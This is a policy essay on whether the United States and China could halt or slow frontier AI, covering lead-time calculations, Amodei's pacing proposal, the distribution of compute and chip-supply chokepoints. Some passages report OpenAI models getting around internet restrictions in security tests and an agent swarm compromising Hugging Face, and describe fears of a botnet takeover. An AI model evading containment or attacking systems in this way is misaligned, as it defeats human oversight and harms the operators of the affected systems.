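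The argument also depends on the follower being less careful than the leader. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's, but offers no measurement of any real country. The leaders' own safety record is mixed. In July, OpenAI's models got around internet restrictions during security tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic has reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. If American and Chinese developers are about equally careful, the United States may still lose its lead by halting alone, but not to more reckless developers.

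### If China stops too

The lost-lead argument is about a ban by the United States alone. Fetterman, Burgum and Johnson all name China as the country that would benefit, but China could not benefit in that way if it were under the same ban. Trump's ranking has no obvious country to take China's place. At his press conference on 20 November, he put the United States first and China second, and said "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Gan likewise finds that when both countries pause, neither loses ground to an advancing rival.

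Opponents can reply that China would not agree. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts did not expect Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to agree to a slowdown. In November Trump said the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but gave no details. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that a joint ban will happen soon, but it does not show that one would fail.

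A more lasting worry is that one side would cheat. Many critics treat the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off stopping but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues reply that this holds only while governments think the prize outweighs the danger. As the expected harm from losing control of AI rises, each country first comes to prefer stopping if the other does, and eventually prefers stopping even if the other continues. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

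Gan shows how the temptation to cheat could grow even while both sides comply. He assumes that they stop improving their models but keep adding compute. A secret project that starts later can then use more chips, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from twelve months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Each side then has less time to discover a breach and respond, and must spend more on monitoring. In his main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. That date depends on values he chose for illustration, but the shrinking warning time follows from the growth in compute. A data-centre moratorium in both countries would largely remove that growth, which a training cap would leave in place, although better algorithms could still help a country that cheats.

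Companies could still relocate under a joint ban, but they would have fewer destinations because China could no longer host them, and Chinese developers would be looking for foreign sites too. Under a moratorium with a chip embargo, an outside country would have to equip new data centres with chips that it already owned, made itself or smuggled in. Under a cap without an embargo or checks on rented chips, relocation would remain fairly easy. Many governments could obtain 1,000 H100s, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in twelve days.

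Adverse selection would change too, because the governments that stay out would tend to be those that fear AI least or most want to catch up, and developers who reject the rules would have reason to move there. These countries would start much further behind the frontier than China is now, and under Gan's formula, a follower that does little research of its own slows sharply once the leaders stop. But a ban meant to last for decades would give them far longer to catch up than the year or two in most of Gan's examples.

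## The case for a slowdown that only buys time

Some people who doubt that a few countries can stop AI still want those countries to slow it down. They argue that even a short delay would be worth having if researchers used it to make AI safer. The best-known advocate is Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

### Amodei's proposal

Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that AI companies must slow down. AI began to advance much faster, he writes, mainly because AI systems had become better at helping to build their successors. Then, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

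His plan begins with outside evaluators, who would get the same access as employees at each AI company so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to admit them whatever its competitors do. AI companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need some help from their governments to do this. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

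Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build better AI without human help.

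The plan depends on keeping ahead of China. Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). To protect that lead, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believes these measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years (quoted in Sputnik, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'*).

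### The employees' letter

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The blogger Simon Willison notes that the signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

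They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi that strongly endorses the request, stresses this point.

People who want governments to be able to slow AI may still oppose a ban on data centres. IFP, an American think tank, responded to the letter by recommending that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification methods, and that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives the risk of "broad bans on new data centers" as a reason to prepare early, since a public backlash against AI could produce badly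 reasoned laws.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the United States would reach some dangerous capability *L* months before China. If only the United States slows down and China keeps its normal speed, the world's first system with that capability will arrive at most *L* months later than it would have, because China will have built one by then.

A gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead. If American companies work at a fraction *r* of their normal speed, and China would otherwise match that normal speed, China draws level after

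**t = L / (1 − r) months**

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper by Lennart Finke, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With that figure, the formula gives the following times.

| American speed | China draws level after | Progress the United States has given up by then |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 7 months |
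| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 7 months |

Every row has the same total, but some months are more useful than others. Amodei's argument about 2023 implies that a leader should save its lead until models are advanced enough to be worth studying. Waiting too long is also risky, as it was under the safety rule in Gan's model that slowed the leader mostly near the end.

A leader that uses up its whole lead on a slowdown also loses its advantage. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a country two years ahead that used perhaps six months of its lead, or a quarter, for safety and kept the rest. A quarter of a seven-month lead would be less than eight weeks.

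Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives a vaguer estimate of the lead, saying China's best models trail by "several months or more". By some measures they are as capable as American ones, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Finke's seven months is about right, Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the lead itself. American companies could not gain that much time on their own unless the lead grew or Chinese progress slowed.

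Chinese progress might slow a little by itself, because a follower learns from the leader. The formula leaves this effect out, but Gan's model includes it. Better methods could shorten the delay again.

Chip controls are meant to slow China much more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which should give it a lead of one to two years. In a policy paper summarised by The Decoder, Anthropic says Chinese companies remain so close because they obtain American computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, and because they copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic claims, in a passage quoted in Cryptonewz's *Anthropic Outlines 3 Measures to Keep US Ahead of China in AI*, that the United States and its allies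 might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both.

That would be long enough for Amodei's purpose, but it might come too late. He expects the controls to widen the lead over three to five years, while the swarm he fears could be 6 to 12 months away. A US slowdown in the near term would have to rely on the lead the country has now.

### If China slows too

If China joined, the slowdown could last until the next competitor caught up, and that competitor is much further behind than China. If that took a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues guess, the longest possible delay would rise from seven months to about 24, enough to cover the year or two that Amodei wants.

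Even a partial slowdown in China would help. Suppose the dangerous capability is 12 months away for American companies and 19 months away for Chinese ones. If Chinese companies worked at three-quarters speed, they would need about 25 months, and the greatest possible delay would rise from 7 months to about 13. The gain is large because China would be slower over the whole distance, including the part that American companies have already covered. Chip controls that cut China's speed by a quarter would increase the possible delay by as much as an agreement that did the same.

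Finke gives the example of a temporary agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute while a few weaker countries stay out. The cap would hold for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when it was safe to raise the limit. Finke expects the cap to slow progress but not stop it.

Members could leave with four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. If an outside country obtained enough chips to match the cap and began to build, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. MIRI wants to make leaving difficult, but a country that is only giving up some of its lead to gain time needs to be able to stop before the lead is gone.

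Finke warns that if developers felt sure the agreement would lapse on a fixed date, they could use its last months to prepare for a burst of development. That burst would undo some of the delay soon after the cap ended.

### Companies that would slow if others did

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's essay. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and that Musk's reply was three words long. Amodei's own support is partly conditional too. The only step Anthropic has committed to taking alone is admitting outside evaluators, and Amodei says that limits on the speed of progress require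 coordination across the industry.

Such statements can all be sincere and still change nothing. If four companies were each willing to slow down provided the other three did, they would keep their word whether they all slowed down or all carried on as they are now. A company that moved first would lose customers and staff with no guarantee that the others would follow.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew the others had stopped. Companies that sincerely support a slowdown have an easier problem, because they need only good evidence that the others are slowing down. It would take a law to restrain the rest. Public statements of support are so easy to make that they don't show which companies are sincere.

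Companies would need a common definition of a slower pace before they could act together, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). They don't have one, and a slower pace could refer to what models can do, how companies divide their compute, or something else. Companies also need a way to check each other, and Singer says the science of verification is still young. Evaluators inside companies would help, and Amodei says they have started work at Anthropic, but they can only confirm a slowdown that a company has agreed to make.

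The US government would also have to cooperate. Leicht thinks it would need to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind any company that refused, because the risk would be almost as great if even one major developer kept going. Some people argue that the president could instead use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to block a slowdown. Trump has called demands for government action part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. The companies are therefore waiting for one another and for the government, which does not want to act while China keeps going.

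### Would the time be long enough to use?

Whether a few months are useful depends on what researchers could do with them. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, another post on thezvi, objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate". MIRI's researchers think a halt may have to last decades. If they are right, a seven-month delay would achieve very little unless governments used it to negotiate a longer one.

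Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, questions whether a lead measured in months means much. A country can be ahead in mathematical reasoning but behind in robotics or in using AI in factories, and the next model release can reverse a narrow lead. He would ask which abilities give one side an advantage the other cannot counter. This makes it hard to plan a slowdown that uses up exactly the available lead. The leader may not notice that it has slowed down too much until a rival releases a better model.

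### Seeking China's help while holding it back

Chinese officials and state media read Amodei's essay as a plan to contain China. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The state newspaper China Daily said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Tom's Hardware). Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese open-source models because it competes with them.

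Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. State media have their own reasons to attack an American company, but this complaint describes the plan accurately. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks, if Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

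The two ways of gaining time, widening the American lead over China and agreeing with China to slow down, may conflict. Suppose chip controls would widen the lead to 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range, but would rule out Chinese cooperation. Without them, the lead would stay at seven months, with some chance of an agreement that allowed a 24-month delay. Giving up the controls would then produce a longer delay on average only if the chance of agreement were above about 65 per cent. Few people would put it that high today. That threshold would be lower if controls did less than Anthropic expects, and higher if the American lead shrank without them.

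Controls may not rule out cooperation. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection reflects its present relations with Washington and could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese regulators already say AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. AI Impacts, a research group, complains that the heads of American AI companies have hardly tried to persuade Xi, despite their wealth and skill at making deals.

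A larger American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if the Chinese government thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American development before the advantage became permanent. American companies would see an 18-month lead as time to work on safety, but the Chinese government could not be sure they would use it that way.

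## How much computing power lies outside the United States and China

About 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

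Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the other countries' small share would still be about 3.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that two American developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together used about 3.3 million in December 2025. The threat that the 3.1 million would pose to a ban depends on who controls them and how many are in one place.

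### Counting chips at the border

Epoch AI published its national shares in October 2026, after combining customs records with figures for domestic production. Packaging, the stage of manufacture that joins the processor to its memory, takes place in Taiwan for nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Most countries therefore have to import their AI chips, and their customs offices record the shipments.

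Counting chips is a misleading way to measure computing power. China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

The American share of new compute has been rising. According to Epoch AI figures published in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If China still received about a tenth in 2026, only about 12 per cent went to other countries. Those countries' total compute is growing, but their share of the world total is probably shrinking.

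Customs records show where a company declared a shipment, but someone may move the chips afterwards. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That range spans about 8 per cent of the world total, so the shares of China and of transit countries could be wrong by several percentage points.

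This error may make the share of computing power outside the two countries look too large. A chip recorded in Malaysia but running in Shenzhen would fall under a joint ban, though Chinese inspectors would still have to find it.

A separate estimate gives a similar Chinese share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute, which would leave at most 1.9 million inside China, or 11 per cent of 17.1 million. ChinaTalk claims its total is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, so the match may be a coincidence.

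Older estimates gave China more and the rest of the world less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75 per cent and China at 15, leaving only 10 per cent for all other countries. Epoch AI reported the same shares as of May 2025. These figures came from a list of large clusters, which are groups of chips linked to work on the same task. Such a list misses chips in small facilities and unreported sites.

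The list was also incomplete for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound. China's share could still be higher in the list than in the customs data, because a few big sites make up a larger share of a partial list than of all the world's chips. The cluster figures also predate the American purchases of late 2025 and 2026.

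### Where the other 18 per cent is

Only 32 countries host data centres suitable for developing advanced AI, according to University of Oxford research cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If the 30 countries besides the United States and China shared the 3.1 million H100-equivalents equally, each would have about 100,000.

Computing power is unevenly distributed. India has about 1.6 per cent of the world total, or some 270,000 H100-equivalents, according to a Hindi-language article by the Indian news outlet ABP Live, which gives no source for the figure. Germany, Japan and France used to be among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI clusters.

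South-East Asia has imported a great deal of hardware, though its final owners can be hard to identify. The region's largest importer of Nvidia equipment is reportedly Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. That would buy nearly 150,000 H100s at the price MIRI gives, about $31,000 each. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed has a complex ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

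### Owners and users

A government can inspect data centres on its territory and give orders to companies headquartered there, even if their data centres are abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026) find in *AI supply chain country report* that these two kinds of influence often belong to different governments. Of the AI supply chain positions the report tracks, Switzerland is linked to nine through its companies but only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam is linked to one through its companies and four through its territory. Neither kind of link by itself proves that a government has control.

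American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This share differs from the 72 per cent located in the United States, because the five companies have chips in other countries and other companies have chips in America. Epoch AI does not track where each owner keeps its hardware, though it notes that the big American cloud companies fairly often build abroad.

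A rough calculation suggests how much computing power American companies have outside the two countries. World compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so about 70 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If the American share of each year's new chips is weighted accordingly, about 69 per cent of that stock was in the United States. The five companies alone owned 71 per cent. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, used nearly 4 per cent more, mostly on hardware it owned.

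American companies would then have had at least 5 or 6 per cent of the world's compute in data centres outside the United States, roughly a quarter of all compute outside the United States and China. Each underlying estimate could be off by several percentage points, so the true share might be much smaller or larger. If it is about right, a law that also bound American companies' foreign data centres would raise the coverage of a joint ban from 82 to about 87 per cent of the world's compute. The governments hosting those data centres might resist, especially if local hospitals and businesses relied on them.

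The company using a chip may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 came from rented chips, many of them in South-East Asia. The rented share rises to a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, if we count only compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

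Some Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, until American regulators clarified in May 2026 that such sales need a licence. One source put the number of servers in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*. A joint ban could cover many of these chips without Malaysia's help if China applied its rules to Chinese companies abroad.

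### How many training runs the outside chips could do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice and trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then contributes

**10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP**

In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least fifty times the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. A run of this size would occupy about 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The table shows how many runs of this size, and how many smaller ones, 3.1 million H100-equivalents could do at once.

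| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Runs at once on 3.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 325 | 9,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 950 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 95 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 | 19 |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. The largest run in the table would need only about 65,000 chips if they used 8-bit arithmetic and ran at half their peak speed, the optimistic assumption behind the twelve-day runs described earlier.

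The stock of computing power has also grown since Stanford's count. That count is close to the total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published in January. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 17.1 million at the end of 2025 would become about 44 million at the end of 2026. Other countries would have about 8 million if they kept 18 per cent of the total, or 6.4 million if they received only 12 per cent of the year's new compute. That would be enough for 40 to 50 training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

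Frontier runs have been getting larger too. If they kept growing fourfold a year, a frontier run in September 2026 would take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the outside countries could do only 10 to 12 runs of that size. This smaller number better indicates whether an outside country could match the current frontier. But if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the growing stock of computing power brings more countries within reach of that level every year.

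### Why nobody could use them all

No single government or company outside the United States and China controls 3.1 million chips. Training needs fast links between chips, so a country with 160,000 H100-equivalents spread among dozens of companies would have to either move them to one place first or train across several sites, which is harder.

Most of the chips are also already in use. OpenAI's experience suggests that even a company devoted to AI may have few free for a final training run. In 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went on experiments instead of final runs. If a developer outside the two countries divided its chips in the same way, less than a quarter would be available for the final run. It would then need more than 640,000 chips in total to do a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is a fifth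 of all the compute outside the two countries at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to train quickly could order data centres to drop their customers, but it would have to accept the disruption and probably compensate the owners.

American ownership reduces the number further. Suppose that American companies that obey the ban own a quarter of the chips outside the two countries, and that half of the rest cannot be diverted from their current work. About 1.2 million chips would be left, enough for seven runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they were suitably grouped. The one-half is an assumption, but even much larger reductions would leave enough hardware for one or two large projects. For anyone who thinks a single project could be catastrophic, that remaining capacity matters more than the drop from 19 runs to seven.

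These obstacles do little to prevent runs at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A company could fit 325 H100-equivalents into part of an ordinary data centre, and India's estimated stock of chips could support more than 800 such runs at once. Enforcing that cap therefore depends on inspection or cooperation in every country with even a modest number of chips, while a cap at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require monitoring far fewer sites.

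### Capacity that does not exist yet

Companies and governments announce data centres years before they open, and usually describe their size by the electrical power they hope to supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts and had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. By that rough conversion, one gigawatt of similar equipment would match about 900,000 H100s. A one-gigawatt data centre outside the United States and China could therefore do five or six training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once, if it were finished, full of chips and free of other work.

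Rankings often mix such plans with chips already running. A chart on Voronoi, a website for data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s. Google's TPUv7, a recent AI chip, matches about 2.3, so the ranking must include a lot of unbuilt capacity. If the chip count is right and every chip is as fast as a TPUv7, the country has closer to 430,000 H100-equivalents. The same correction reduces Saudi Arabia's 7 million to about 120,000.

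The Gulf states still have ambitious plans, but Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Even specialist data can mix installed and planned chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports on more than 60 very large sites that were operating or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. The sites together represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, supposedly 27 per cent of the compute deployed worldwide. That would put the world total at 44 million in July, but Stanford's figure, if it grew 2.6-fold a year, gives less than 30 million. The most likely explanation is that the 12 million includes chips for unfinished buildings. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey,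 avoids this problem by counting deployed, installing and announced Nvidia chips separately.

India has the largest plans of any country with a known figure for existing capacity. ABP Live reports that it had about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in 2025 and could have 10 by 2030. At OpenAI's ratio, India's 270,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 0.3 gigawatts, a fifth of the 2025 total. If AI's share stayed the same, 10 gigawatts of data centres would provide about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or more if newer chips did more work per watt. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced over $67.5 billion of investment in Indian AI and cloud infrastructure, so American companies would own a substantial part of this capacity.

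Forecasts of electricity use suggest that most new capacity will still go to the United States and China. International Energy Agency figures cited by ABP Live show data centres worldwide using about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Of the extra 530 terawatt-hours, the United States would use 240, China 175, Europe 45 and all other countries about 70. India's 10 gigawatts would use about 57 terawatt-hours in 2030, and India's increase alone would take up most of that 70, so either India will fall short of 10 gigawatts or the agency has underestimated growth outside the leading countries.

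Growth in South-East Asia is especially uncertain because it depends on American permission. Since November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres announced in those countries may have to wait for chips or end up with American owners.

### Developers in other countries

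A country can have chips without anyone there using them to build frontier models. Poleg uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to compare how much compute developers in different countries have used for training. By August 2026, developers in the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The database includes only selected models and would miss a secret or little-noticed project. Even so, the share of training done by developers in other countries seems to be far below those countries' 18 per cent share of chips.

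Some developers outside the two countries release large models, such as the French company Mistral, which released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. But to take over the frontier, an outside developer would need much more compute than these companies have used so far, as well as engineers who know how to run very large clusters. Indian experts warn that their country could end up hosting foreign AI systems without building its own. India has many software engineers but less compute than any of the five American developers in Epoch AI's comparison. SpaceX's AI division, which used the least of the five, had about 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than twice India's estimated total.

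## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and how much leaks past controls

The chips already outside the United States and China could support several frontier training runs, but a country that wanted to keep pace would need many more every year. If other countries had received no new chips after the end of 2025, they would finish 2026 with about 3.1 million H100-equivalents instead of roughly 6.4 to 8 million. An airtight embargo could therefore leave them, after its first year, with half or less of the compute they would otherwise have.

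Whether the American and Chinese governments could impose such an embargo depends on who makes the chips. Production has several chokepoints, steps that only one or a few firms can perform, and most are in neither country.

### From design to server

American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the four leading American designers. The US government could, on its own, forbid them to supply countries that hadn't joined the ban, and the Chinese government could do the same to Huawei and smaller Chinese designers. But a company in one of those countries could design its own chip, and would then need a factory to make it.

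The factory would probably belong to TSMC, which makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC's first plant in Arizona now makes 4-nanometre chips, the generation that includes Nvidia's H200, and the company plans five more plants there. Each new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. For now, the United States could not cut off the supply of advanced chips just by controlling factories on its own soil.

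A chip factory needs lithography machines to print circuits, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy these machines, and Epoch AI expects it to be unable to make chips denser than 5-nanometre-class ones until at least the end of the decade. Chinese replacements for the machines probably won't be ready before 2030. A country outside the ban with less money and fewer engineers than China would presumably take longer to develop its own. But refusing to sell new machines would not stop those already running in Taiwan and South Korea.

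An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. SK Hynix and Micron together have close to 80 per cent of the market, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), and Samsung has roughly 20 per cent.

TSMC then does the packaging using CoWoS, a process that nearly every major AI chip requires. Many other companies can build the finished chips into servers, so that step is not a chokepoint.

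| Step | Main firms | Whose cooperation an embargo needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | The United States and China only |
| Lithography machines | ASML | The Netherlands |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

A modern AI chip needs all of these inputs, so the coalition would not have to win over every supplier. If Taiwan refused to make chips for countries outside the coalition, those countries would lose access to about nine-tenths of advanced chip manufacturing and nearly all advanced packaging. If South Korea refused to sell them memory and the United States restricted Micron's sales, they could still make processors but would have to use slower memory. Losing ASML's machines would hurt them more gradually, by preventing new factories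 from opening.

Some steps would also be easier to police than others. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers produce HBM and advanced packaging almost exclusively for AI, so an inspector could treat any order for them as suspicious. Processors would be harder to police because the same factories make chips for phones, personal computers and networking equipment. The four American designers took only about 11 per cent of leading-edge processor capacity in 2024 and 2025, and an outside company could try to pass off an AI chip as something else.

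Refusing customers would be expensive for Taiwan and South Korea. The four designers spent about $52 billion on chip components in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia outside state ownership. Under a data-centre moratorium in the United States and China, these suppliers would lose much of their American business and have to turn away their remaining customers. A training cap would cost them less, because American companies could keep buying chips for other uses.

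### American law beyond American borders

The United States can legally restrict some sales by foreign chip suppliers. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, if an Indian company designs an AI chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, the sale may still need an American licence, because advanced factories depend on American tools.

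The AI-chip version of the rule covers shipments to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, kept that scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. To cut off a country outside the ban, Washington would therefore mostly have to change its lists of destinations and users, which is simpler than creating a new kind of control.

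Foreign factories already have to help with enforcement by presuming that an advanced processor is meant for a data centre. The November revision left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer lacks American approval. They have reason to be careful, since Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

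But American inspectors cannot enter a factory in Taiwan at will. Washington's main leverage over a company is the threat to cut it off from American technology and customers. A moratorium would shrink Nvidia's and Google's orders, which would weaken that threat but not remove it. Two other American firms, Apple and Qualcomm, together provided about a third of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to IFP.

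American export law has limits, too. It covers goods, software and technology, and BIS used to advise that it did not cover selling computing power as a service. The November revision tries to restrict such services for companies from China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, questions whether BIS has the authority to do all of this, since Congress has not passed a bill that would expressly grant it. The legal authority for an embargo on chips is much clearer than for a ban on renting them.

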